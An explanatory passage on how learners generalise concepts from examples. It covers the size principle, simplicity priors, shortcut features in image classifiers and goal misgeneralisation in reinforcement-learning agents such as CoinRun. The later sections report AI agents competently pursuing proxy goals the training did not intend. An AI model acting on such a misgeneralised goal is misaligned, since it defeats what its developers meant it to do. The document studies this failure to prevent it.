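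The explanation is that four random even numbers would probably not all be powers of two. There are 50 even numbers in the range, so each has a 1 in 50 chance of being drawn if the concept is "even numbers". There are only six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so under that concept each has a 1 in 6 chance. For a concept *h* with |*h*| members, the probability of drawing a particular sequence of *n* members, with repeats allowed, is

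P(examples | *h*) = (1/|*h*|)^*n*.

The first example favours powers of two over even numbers by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. The second raises this to 69 to 1, the third to 579 to 1, and the fourth to (50/6)^4, about 4,800 to 1. Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* calls this the *size principle*, by which smaller concepts that fit the examples become exponentially more likely than larger ones as examples accumulate. After four examples, even a learner that began by giving "even numbers" a hundred times the weight of "powers of two" would favour powers of two by 48 to 1.

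The preference disappears if the numbers were chosen without regard to the concept. Suppose the learner picks 16, 8, 2 and 64 itself, and the teacher says "yes" to each. That all four are powers of two is now a coincidence in the learner's choices, which is not evidence about the concept. The teacher would have said "yes" to all four under either concept, so the ratio is 1 to 1.

The two assumptions lead to very different predictions. Suppose the candidates are "powers of two", "even numbers" and "all numbers up to 100", with equal initial weight, the examples are all powers of two, and the question is whether 88 belongs. If the examples were chosen independently of the concept, the probability is two thirds, because two of the three candidates include 88, and a hundred more powers of two would not change it. If the examples were random members of the concept, the probability is about 1 in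 4,500 after four examples. Under the first assumption, a learner needs a negative example, such as a "no" for 10, to rule out "even numbers".

Tenenbaum tested whether people reason this way. Six people saw dots on a screen and were told that these were random examples of healthy combinations of cholesterol and insulin levels. They had to draw the rectangle that contained all the healthy combinations. Each person completed 216 trials, in which Tenenbaum varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and how far they spread. People extended the rectangle further beyond the dots when the dots were widely spread, and kept it closer to them when there were many. The size principle predicts both patterns. A learner that draws the smallest rectangle around the dots would never go beyond them, and one that ignores how the dots were chosen would go the same distance beyond them every time.

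The size principle can also narrow a concept too far. "Powers of two except 32" has five members and fits all four examples, so the principle favours it over "powers of two" by (6/5)^4, or about 2 to 1. It favours the set containing only 2, 8, 16 and 64 over "powers of two" by about 5 to 1. If the learner gave every possible set the same initial weight, it would always adopt exactly the examples it had seen, so it needs a prior that gives such artificial concepts little weight. Tenenbaum set one by hand for 5,090 candidate concepts, and researchers have since taken priors over number concepts from language models.

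A more serious limitation for the orange task is that the proxies are nearly the same size as the intended concept. The crate of 1,000 items contains 988 real oranges and 995 round, orange-coloured things. Suppose the teacher draws 100 real oranges at random, putting each one back, and none is green-skinned. The size principle then favours "fruit of the sweet orange tree" over "round, orange-coloured thing" by (995/988)^100, or only about 2 to 1, whereas one persimmon labelled "no" would rule out the proxy.

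### How people learn words from a few examples

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) tested whether word learning follows the size principle. They taught 22 adults made-up words such as "fep" with photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The adults saw either one example of a word, such as a Dalmatian, or three, which might be three Dalmatians, three different kinds of dog or three different animals. They then helped a puppet that spoke another language pick out the feps from 24 other pictures.

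Three Dalmatians labeled "fep" rule out no more categories than one does, because "fep" could still mean "Dalmatian", "dog" or "animal". A learner that only eliminates candidates would therefore learn the same thing from three examples as from one. But if "fep" meant "dog", three randomly chosen feps would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

Xu and Tenenbaum also ran two experiments with children aged three and four, with 36 children in each. In the first, the children chose freely from 24 toys, and many picked only a few. In the second, the experimenter held up ten toys and asked about each. Children who saw only one example heard it named three times, so they heard the word as often as those who saw three examples. The table shows how often the adults, and the children in the second experiment, extended the word to others of the same everyday kind (other dogs) and of the same broad class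 (other animals). The percentages are averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples shown | Adults: same kind | Adults: same class | Children: same kind | Children: same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three nearly identical objects | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three of the same kind | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three of the same class | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

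Both groups narrowed the word's meaning sharply after three nearly identical examples, without seeing a negative example. Repetition of the word doesn't explain the children's result, because they heard it three times either way. The free-choice experiment gave weaker results. Extension to the same kind fell from 31 per cent to 13 per cent after three nearly identical toys. It rose to 47 per cent after three toys of the same kind, but this increase was not statistically significant.

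In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank later ran five repetitions of another Xu and Tenenbaum study, which had tested the assumption about sampling directly. Some people saw a teacher choose all three examples of a new word. Others saw one example, chose two more themselves and learned that their choices were correct. Both groups ended up with three examples of the same narrow type. Xu and Tenenbaum had tested only 14 adults and found that people extended the word less widely when the teacher chose, as the size principle predicts. Across the five repetitions, Lewis and Frank found a much smaller difference in the same direction. In the first repetition, which included 195 people in the analysis, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

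Lewis and Frank also describe a study in which people stopped narrowing the word when they saw the examples one after another instead of all together, perhaps because they had to remember more. Jenkins et al. (2015) tested the theory's further prediction that children who know more about a category should narrow a word more after several similar examples. In two experiments, the more knowledgeable children instead extended it more widely. People seem to take account of how their examples were chosen, but less consistently than the formula suggests, so a teacher who shows three Dalmatians can't rely on learners to infer that the word excludes other dogs.

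### Near misses

A negative example settles such questions directly, but some negatives are far more informative than others. In his 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, Patrick Winston described a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from drawings of toy blocks. Its first example showed two upright blocks with a third lying across the top. Winston then showed it *near misses*, structures that fail to be arches because of one important difference. In one, the uprights touched each other, and the program learned that there must be a gap between them. In another, the top block lay on the ground, and the program learned that the uprights must support it. It then learned from a positive example with a wedge on top that the top piece didn't have to be a brick.

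After the first orange, a near miss removes more rules than any other negative example. Sixteen of the 82 rules are left at that point, one for each possible selection of the four attributes. A negative example removes those that require none of the attributes it lacks. A green apple, which lacks only the colour, removes eight of the 16. An example that lacks two attributes removes four, and one that lacks three removes two. A grey stone, which lacks all four, removes only the rule "accept anything".

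A near miss also shows why the answer was "no". When the teacher rejected the carrot, the learner couldn't tell whether it was because of its shape or because it didn't grow on a tree. Only the colour could explain why the teacher rejected the apple. If the teacher had followed the orange with an apple, an oval kumquat, a pumpkin and an inedible round, orange-coloured tree fruit, and had rejected all four, only the rule that requires all four attributes would have remained.

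A learner given random examples needs many more of them to identify the concept. Only the kumquat can rule out "orange-coloured, edible and tree-grown", and each of the other near misses also rules out a description that no other example can. If all 16 kinds of object were equally common, the learner would need about 33 random draws on average to see all four near misses. With forty attributes, forty near misses would be enough, but the chance of getting any particular one in a random draw would be less than one in a trillion.

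A *distinguishing example* is a labelled case on which the intended concept and a particular proxy disagree. The four near misses distinguish the intended concept from rules that leave out one attribute, and a wax orange labelled "no" distinguishes oranges from the proxy "round, orange-coloured thing". Positive examples can also be distinguishing examples, as a green-skinned orange is for rules that require the colour.

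What counts as a near miss depends on how the learner describes things. Winston's program could learn from the touching blocks because it could already represent whether two blocks touched. The robot with the camera couldn't learn from a wax orange in the same way. The teacher also has to think of the difference in advance, which is unlikely in a case like the poisoned burrito.

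## How a preference for simple concepts settles what the examples leave open

If the teacher doesn't think to show a wax orange, the examples may not distinguish "round, orange-coloured thing" from "fruit of the sweet orange tree", and the learner has to choose between them using its prior. Many learners, human and machine, prefer the simpler of two concepts that fit equally well. Whether this leads them to the intended concept depends on what they find simple.

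### Counting in bits

A *simplicity prior* expresses this preference in numbers. The learner writes each candidate concept as a string of 0s and 1s in some description language. If the shortest description of a concept takes *L* bits, the concept gets a weight of 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight is the probability of producing that description by flipping a fair coin *L* times. The weights sum to at most 1, as long as no complete description is the beginning of a longer one.

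Suppose, for illustration, that "round and orange-coloured" takes 20 bits to describe and "fruit of the sweet orange tree" takes 60, because the second requires specifying what a tree is and which kind is meant. The proxy is 40 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) times the weight of the intended concept. An ordinary orange fits both concepts equally well, so adding more of them as examples doesn't change this ratio.

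If the teacher draws real oranges at random from the crate of 1,000 items, the size principle slowly reduces the proxy's 40-bit lead, but overcoming it would take about 3,900 oranges. About one in 200 of the real oranges is green-skinned, so the teacher would almost certainly draw one long before then, and that single example would rule out the proxy.

If the labels are certain, any one distinguishing example, such as a wax orange labelled "no", cuts the proxy's weight to zero. If 1 per cent of labels are wrong, a "no" for a wax orange has a probability of 0.99 under the intended concept and 0.01 under the proxy, so each such label divides the proxy's lead by 99. After six labels the lead is down to 1.2 to one, and the seventh puts the intended concept ahead by 85 to one. This assumes that the labelling mistakes are independent, so seven labels from one person who can't tell wax from fruit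 are much weaker evidence.

Even when the labels are certain, the learner can add exceptions to the proxy instead of abandoning it. If each exception adds 10 bits, "round, orange-coloured and not wax" takes 30 bits and is still favoured over the intended concept by about a billion to one. The proxy becomes as long as the intended concept only after four exceptions. So the teacher would do better to show one wax orange, one persimmon, one rubber ball, one green-skinned orange and one small pumpkin than to show seven wax oranges.

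### Short in which language?

All these lengths depend on the description language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much this matters with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but an emerald dug up afterwards cannot be both.

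Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on the learner's basic colour words. If each basic colour word takes 10 bits and the date and the "if" take another 25, a learner who starts with "green" and "blue" needs 10 bits for "green" and 45 for "grue", because defining "grue" uses both colour words. Another learner might start with "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. This learner has to define green as "grue if examined before the date, bleen otherwise", which takes 45 bits. After seeing the same emeralds, each learner favours its own basic word by 2^35 to one.

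Whether green or grue can be recognised without knowing the date depends on the observer's senses. People can see that something is green without knowing the date, but can't tell whether it is grue. A robot whose camera will swap its green and blue signals on the date in grue's definition could recognise grue things directly, but would need a calendar to find the green ones.

A theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. Let *K*_A(*x*) be the length of the shortest description of *x* in language A. If A and B are both universal, which means that each can express any computation, then for every *x*

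|*K*_A(*x*) − *K*_B(*x*)| ≤ *c*,

where *c* depends on the two languages but not on *x*. To prove it, write an interpreter for B in language A and put it in front of the shortest B description of *x*. The result is a description in A that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

This doesn't help much with five pieces of fruit. Even a compact interpreter might take 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text, and there is no upper limit on an interpreter's length, because anyone can design a language with a bizarre set of basic words. If *c* is 10,000, the length of each concept can change by up to 10,000 bits, so the proxy's 40-bit lead in one language could be a lead of 20,040 bits in another, or a deficit of 19,960.

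The constant matters less as the number of corrected judgements grows. Suppose the learner judges each new case by a weighted vote of all the concepts that still fit, as in the halving algorithm. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and each mistake removes at least half of what remains. The intended concept always keeps its weight of 2^(−60), so the learner can make at most 60 mistakes. In a language where the concept takes 10,060 bits, the limit is 10,060 mistakes, which may be tolerable over ten million judgements. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a similar bound for learners that predict with probabilities.

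No computable method would eventually learn every pattern a computer can produce, either. Sterkenburg presents an argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method for predicting the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s, a program can produce a series by always choosing a digit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. The method will never learn to predict that series. Every learner therefore needs assumptions that help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

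In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) considers dependence on a language to be the main limitation of this approach to learning. He mentions Ebtekar and colleagues' possible solution of favouring programs that are short for someone with access to all existing information. The learner would then count only the bits it has to add.

### Why "smile" is short for a person

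Part of Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard's plan, which concerned what a machine would learn from pictures of smiling people, depends on description length. "The expression of a happy person" is a short description for people because they already have the ideas of an expression, happiness and a person. At 10 bits for each idea, it takes 30 bits. A machine that starts from pixels has to spell out all three ideas, which might take 5,000 bits, while a rule about curved, mouth-like patterns of pixels might take 300. The pixel rule also accepts a smiley badge, but the machine would favour it by thousands of bits, and no realistic number of ordinary photographs would reverse that preference.

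The order can reverse if the machine has to account for much more than the labelled pictures. Suppose it must also compress a huge collection of photographs, letters and historical records. People appear almost everywhere in it, so a 5,000-bit model of people and their moods would pay for itself many times over. The relevant quantity is then roughly

*K*(smile | data) = *K*(smile and data together) − *K*(data),

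the extra bits that "smile" costs a learner that has already described the data. With the model of people in place, the intended concept costs about 30 bits, and the rule about pixels still costs up to 300.

How well this works depends on whether the machine's best compression of the data uses human concepts. It probably uses "person", because human records are hard to make sense of without that concept. Other concepts are less certain, since people keep some categories because they are useful given human bodies and purposes. A machine that has the right concept must still identify it from the examples, and whether it would then pursue it is a separate question.

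### Values and planning errors

A distinguishing example can correct a bad prior only if such an example exists. There may be none if the concept is "what this person wants" and the examples are things the person does. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves a result of this kind. It splits a person into a reward function *R*, which describes what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions. Together they produce a policy, a list of what the person does in every situation. The learner knows the whole policy and has to work out *p* and *R*.

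Take someone who always chooses an orange from the fruit bowl. Four explanations fit equally well:

- The person likes oranges and plans sensibly.
- The person hates oranges and plans perversely, always doing what serves those wishes worst.
- The person wants nothing and acts out of fixed habit.
- The person wants only to perform the very actions that make up the policy, and plans sensibly.

Any explanation that fits also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy. The last two explanations consist of the policy plus a few extra bits, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The second explanation reverses the signs of both parts of the first, so the two are almost the same length. A simplicity prior therefore can't rule out the second explanation, although a machine that acted on it would try to keep oranges away from the person. More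 observation doesn't help either, because all four explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the true explanation is probably longer than the empty ones. It has to include the details of human error, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay for chocolate, and why it affects the price they will pay for wine less. It also has to settle which choices count as errors, and people disagree about that. Mindermann and Armstrong present this part of their argument as a conjecture. They also acknowledge that their result fails in a language designed to give the true explanation a very short code, so they assume a "reasonable" language, which nobody has managed to define.

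They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it can't get from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. A teacher could try to supply them by labelling some choices as errors, but labelling is behaviour too, so the learner would have to assume the labels are sincere.

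### What neural networks find simple

Neural networks have something like a simplicity prior, even though engineers don't usually build one in. If a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are set at random, some functions turn up far more often than others. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2018 that the probability of getting a function falls exponentially as its complexity rises, much as in the 2^(−*L*) rule.

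That didn't show that the preference for simplicity made networks learn well, because researchers could not easily change the preference and see what happened. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened it in one kind of network by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. They trained networks on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, and there are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. They gave each network the right answers for 64 combinations and had it predict the other 64.

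About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the 64 answers. A learner that picked one at random did no better than chance, for the same reason that the unrestricted learner could not classify pumpkins. Networks with the usual strong preference for simple functions made far fewer errors than networks with a weaker preference when the target function was simple, but all of them did badly when it was very complex.

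Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. It failed because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. If each has a probability of about 2^(−*K*), the two factors cancel, and simple and complex functions as groups are about equally likely. If the probability falls any more slowly, complex functions are more likely as a group. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the preference in ordinary networks exactly offsets this growth.

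Training can add to the preference through weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling a network's parameters towards zero. Musat proved a related result for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly and store their parameters with limited precision. For complex functions, the smallest total parameter size that can compute a function grows in line with *K*/log₂ *K*, where *K* is the length of the shortest program for it. The logarithm comes from the information needed to record where each non-zero parameter sits in the network. So the smallest network for a task, measured this way, is also close to the shortest description of it. The theorem covers only the best possible solution and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

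The theorem also leaves open whether a function that is short to encode in a network is the one the teacher meant. In 2020 Harshay Shah and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that either half of the image was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied on the digit, which was easier to recognise, and ignored the vehicle. If the digit later stopped matching the label, the networks would misclassify images even though the vehicle still indicated the right label.

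Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will switch from a simple feature to a better one. They treat learning as compression, in which describing a model takes a fixed number of bits and each label it predicts badly adds more. With few examples, the description makes up most of the total, so the simplest model needs the fewest bits. As examples accumulate, the errors add bits until a longer, more accurate model needs fewer overall.

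In the crate of oranges example, the intended concept is 40 bits longer than the proxy. The proxy is wrong about 17 items in 1,000, and if 1 per cent of labels are wrong, each of these errors adds a penalty of about 6.6 bits. On average, these penalties cancel the proxy's 40-bit advantage after about 355 random items. If unusual items were ten times rarer, it would take about 3,550 items.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified images of digits as above or below 5. Each image had a colour that usually matched the answer and a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. Colour was the simplest clue. The watermarks could be highly predictive, but using them meant memorising the whole bank. The networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor would.

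More data therefore first leads the learner to reject proxies that are simpler than the intended concept, like the colour. Later it can lead the learner to adopt more complex proxies, like the watermarks, if these predict the labels slightly better than the intended concept does. A preference for simplicity protects the learner from these complex proxies, so removing it would not be a general solution.

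Researchers disagree about how far to trust a preference for simple concepts. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), Damien Teney and colleagues built networks with different degrees of this preference and found that a simplicity prior improved results on image tasks. *A Modern Look* argues that the preference's role varies with the type of task. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. Vision took millions of years to evolve and has puzzled engineers for decades, so if a tiny network seems to solve a vision problem, it has probably found a superficial clue that will fail elsewhere. The paper therefore proposes training a deliberately small network on a dataset as a test. If the network succeeds, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. This test would catch "round and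 orange-coloured", but it could also raise a false alarm about a concept that really is simple.

### Human text as a prior

Nothing about a network with random starting parameters makes "fruit of the sweet orange tree" a simple concept for it. The concept is probably simpler for a language model trained on a large amount of human writing, because people often mention oranges and rarely need a word that covers both oranges and rubber balls.

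A language model gives every text a probability, which translates directly into a description length. A text with probability 2^(−*L*) takes about *L* bits in the most efficient code based on that model, so common phrases get short codes. "Oranges" is therefore likely to be shorter than "round, orange-coloured things, whether or not they are fruit", and the proxy's 40-bit advantage can become a disadvantage.

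Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, tested this idea on Tenenbaum's number game. Given examples like 16, 8, 2 and 64, a language model proposes up to 100 concepts in English, such as "a power of two". A second step translates each concept into a short program that lists its members. The system then weights each concept by its prior and by how well it explains the examples, using the size principle with an allowance for errors. In the basic version, the prior is the probability that a small language model assigns to the concept's English wording.

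This basic version matched the ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants fairly well with only 50 to 100 proposed concepts, where Tenenbaum had used more than 5,000 hand-made ones. A second version, with its prior adjusted to fit other human ratings, matched them very closely. When Ellis had the system express its concepts in Python instead of English, the match became much worse, even after adjusting the prior. The same examples led to different judgements because the concepts that are short in Python differ from those that are short in English.

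When GPT-4 alone was asked directly whether each number belonged, its answers were quite unlike people's. Ellis points out that this doesn't make them wrong, since nothing determines whether 30 belongs with 60. But the difference matters to a teacher who wants the learner to agree with people.

In a second experiment, Ellis used 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue object", which 1,596 people had tried to learn from labelled examples. The full system accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's answers and was within 3 percentage points of their accuracy. The unadjusted prior was not enough here because it depended heavily on how a rule was worded, and people can word a complex rule in many ways.

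Ellis then tested two new concepts, shapes in the most common colour and shapes in the least common colour. Sixteen people learned these within a few rounds, and the system did about as well. A rival system with 28 hand-picked logical building blocks could not learn either, because no combination of the blocks expressed them. English gave Ellis's system both a better prior and a larger hypothesis space. However, all of Ellis's concepts involve numbers or simple shapes that a program can check exactly, so the results don't show whether English would help a robot with a camera tell wax from fruit.

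*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examines how the order of the examples affects what people infer. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and largely stick to it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If the 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and disregard the 31. The order should make no difference to a learner that weighs every concept, because multiplying the same probabilities in a different order gives the same result. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the effect with a system that keeps only 70 candidate concepts at a time and uses a language model to revise them after each new number. With 20 candidates, the system behaved more like people distracted by a memory task. A teacher can therefore mislead a learner with limited memory by showing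 an unusual example too early.

### Whether language models generalise as people do

Pretraining on human text gives language models many human concepts, but they may not choose among them as people do. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's o1-mini on the number game, using 255 sets of examples that people had already judged. After a single example, such as 10, people accept some nearby numbers and some that fit a rule, such as multiples of five, but o1-mini rarely accepted any number except the example. With more examples, its judgments became more like people's, but they still relied more on arithmetical rules and less on how close a number was to the examples.

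Bazigaran and Sohn compared people's and o1-mini's answers with several versions of Tenenbaum's theory. The version that best described o1-mini had no prior and chose the concept that made the examples most probable. This explains o1-mini's caution after one example, because the concept that makes 10 most probable is the set that contains only 10. The same version described people's answers worst, and fitting them required both a prior and an average over many concepts. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, all now old, like o1-mini, showed even less of a pattern.

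In a much larger comparison, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 models, released up to April 2026, through 258 psychology experiments and measured how well each model's average answers tracked people's. On the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in human answers. When the human group was split in half, each half's answers predicted the other's at 93 per cent, after a correction for the halves' smaller size. Larger models did better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics or coding. Most of these experiments are about things like blame or other people's beliefs, so the scores are only indirect evidence about learning concepts from examples.

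In the number game task, people and models saw the examples 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only two of the 11 people (18 per cent) said yes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said yes in every run, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. Wu and colleagues picked this case because the disagreement was so large, so it isn't typical.

Both answers are reasonable. "Odd numbers" fits the examples and is a very short description. But there are 50 odd numbers up to 100 and only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so after three examples the size principle favours the range by 2^3, or 8 to 1. It seems that the models gave more weight to the short rule and that people gave more weight to the range or something like it. If the teacher meant the range, adding 16 to the examples would rule out "odd numbers".

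## When a correlated feature replaces the intended concept

In the number game, one more example could separate "odd numbers" from the range. Many real training sets contain no such example, because two features occur together in every case. Suppose a teacher photographs 500 oranges from a shop that puts a sticker on each one, and 500 other kitchen items without stickers. "Fruit of the sweet orange tree" and "thing with a sticker" both fit all 1,000 labels. The learner adopts whichever concept is easier to learn, and that may well be the sticker, which looks the same in every picture.

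Engineers normally test a trained program on examples they kept out of training. That would expose a learner that had only memorised its photographs, like the one with the papayas, but not this one if the held-out photographs come from the same shop and kitchen, because stickers predict the labels there too. A bigger test from the same places doesn't help either. If one case in 1,000 were an orange that had lost its sticker, a test with 200 photographs would have an 18 per cent chance of including one. Even then, the score would probably drop only from 100 to 99.5 per cent, and few engineers would investigate that.

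### A fable about tanks and a real case with X-rays

The best-known story about this failure is probably not true. In Yudkowsky's 2008 version, researchers train a neural network for the US Army on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest. The network labels 100 held-out photographs perfectly, but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones.

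Versions of the tank story differ on the weather and many other details. In Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, the photos with tanks are the sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation that collects decades of retellings, includes a version in which the photographer took the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the network learned the angle of the shadows. In another, the two rolls of film had been developed differently. In a third, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. Nobody has found a primary source, and a 1992 version quoted in *Detecting Tanks* already calls the story a legend. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, it probably began in the 1960s, when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin raised the possibility of such an error at a conference talk about an early network. Its researchers had apparently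 built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem.

A more recent popular example, the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, did exist, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

This has also happened by accident. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) mentions a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. It also mentions a pneumonia study by John Zech and colleagues (2018), who measured the effect in detail by training networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the others. A network could also identify the source of an X-ray more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

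Zech's team scored each program by how often it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Ranking by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every X-ray from the other hospital system, scored 86 per cent. The trained network scored 93 per cent on held-out X-rays from those two systems, but only 82 per cent on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. It had evidently learned something about pneumonia, since it still did far better than guessing, but part of its success came from recognising the hospital. When the team chose training X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common in both systems, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out X-rays from the systems it was trained on.

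### The coin at the end of the level

Systems that act can learn proxies in the same way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, letting it try out actions and rewarding it only when it touched the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

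When the coin was then moved to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin throughout training.

The number of coins the agent collected understates the failure, because an agent running through a level will touch some by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A crude policy of moving right and jumping at random got it in 55.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.6-point difference may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check by making the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

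"Go right" doesn't fully describe what the system learned, because its two parts learned different proxies from the same reward on the same levels. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it walked through and kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

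In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on what the teacher meant, since "yellow thing" and "line" fitted the training equally well. In the coin experiment, people feel sure about the intended concept because they know what coins are for in video games, which the agent did not know.

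Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells a remedy for this problem, let an agent explore 50 of the changed levels without reward. Their software then generated two possible goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right, and a person picked the correct one from a pair of pictures. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of levels. This is a clear improvement, but the method is proprietary, and they tested it only on this game.

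### Losing an ability and pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Shah and colleagues distinguished this from ordinary incompetence by using an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the bot.

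When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it could no longer navigate, got stuck near the top of the map and scored about zero. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated well but followed the bot from one penalty to the next, and did much worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its own past reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. This second failure was more harmful than the first because the agent could still navigate, and so carried out the wrong task efficiently.

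Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could also have achieved the intended goal in the new situation. The system's behaviour has to fit a different goal instead of the intended one, but the system doesn't have to "want" anything.

The same pattern appeared in Gopher, a DeepMind language model from 2021, when it was given ten short example dialogues in its prompt. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression such as *x* + *y* − 3, and the computer asked for the unknown values before answering. All ten expressions had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when a user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever you don't know" and "ask at least one question before you answer".

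Sometimes the agent causes the distribution shift itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields gave protection. Its training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In a 200-step test, the agent destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included time after the monsters were destroyed, went back to collecting apples.

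Most of these examples show only that goal misgeneralisation can happen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of them to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it would happen in practice.

### How many distinguishing levels are enough

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, the agent became much better at going for it. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed only in the last fifth of each level, and it could then find them anywhere in the level. Such small changes aren't always enough. In one of Langosco's mazes, a mouse learned to run to the corner where the cheese had always been. It kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

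In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) systematically varied the share of such levels. They call a level non-distinguishing if every perfect way of pursuing the proxy also pursues the true goal perfectly. For example, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go to the corner". A level is distinguishing if some perfect way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, *C*.

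They first proved that distinguishing levels can have no effect on ordinary training if there are too few of them. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within a margin ε of it. If α is no greater than ε, training can therefore stop at a mouse that ignores the cheese. With a margin of 1 per cent, for example, having the cheese elsewhere in one maze in 1,000 might make no difference. If that mouse is then put in mazes that are nearly all distinguishing, it loses more than *C* on nearly every one. The proof shows only that this can happen, because the outcome also depends on which goal is easier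 to learn.

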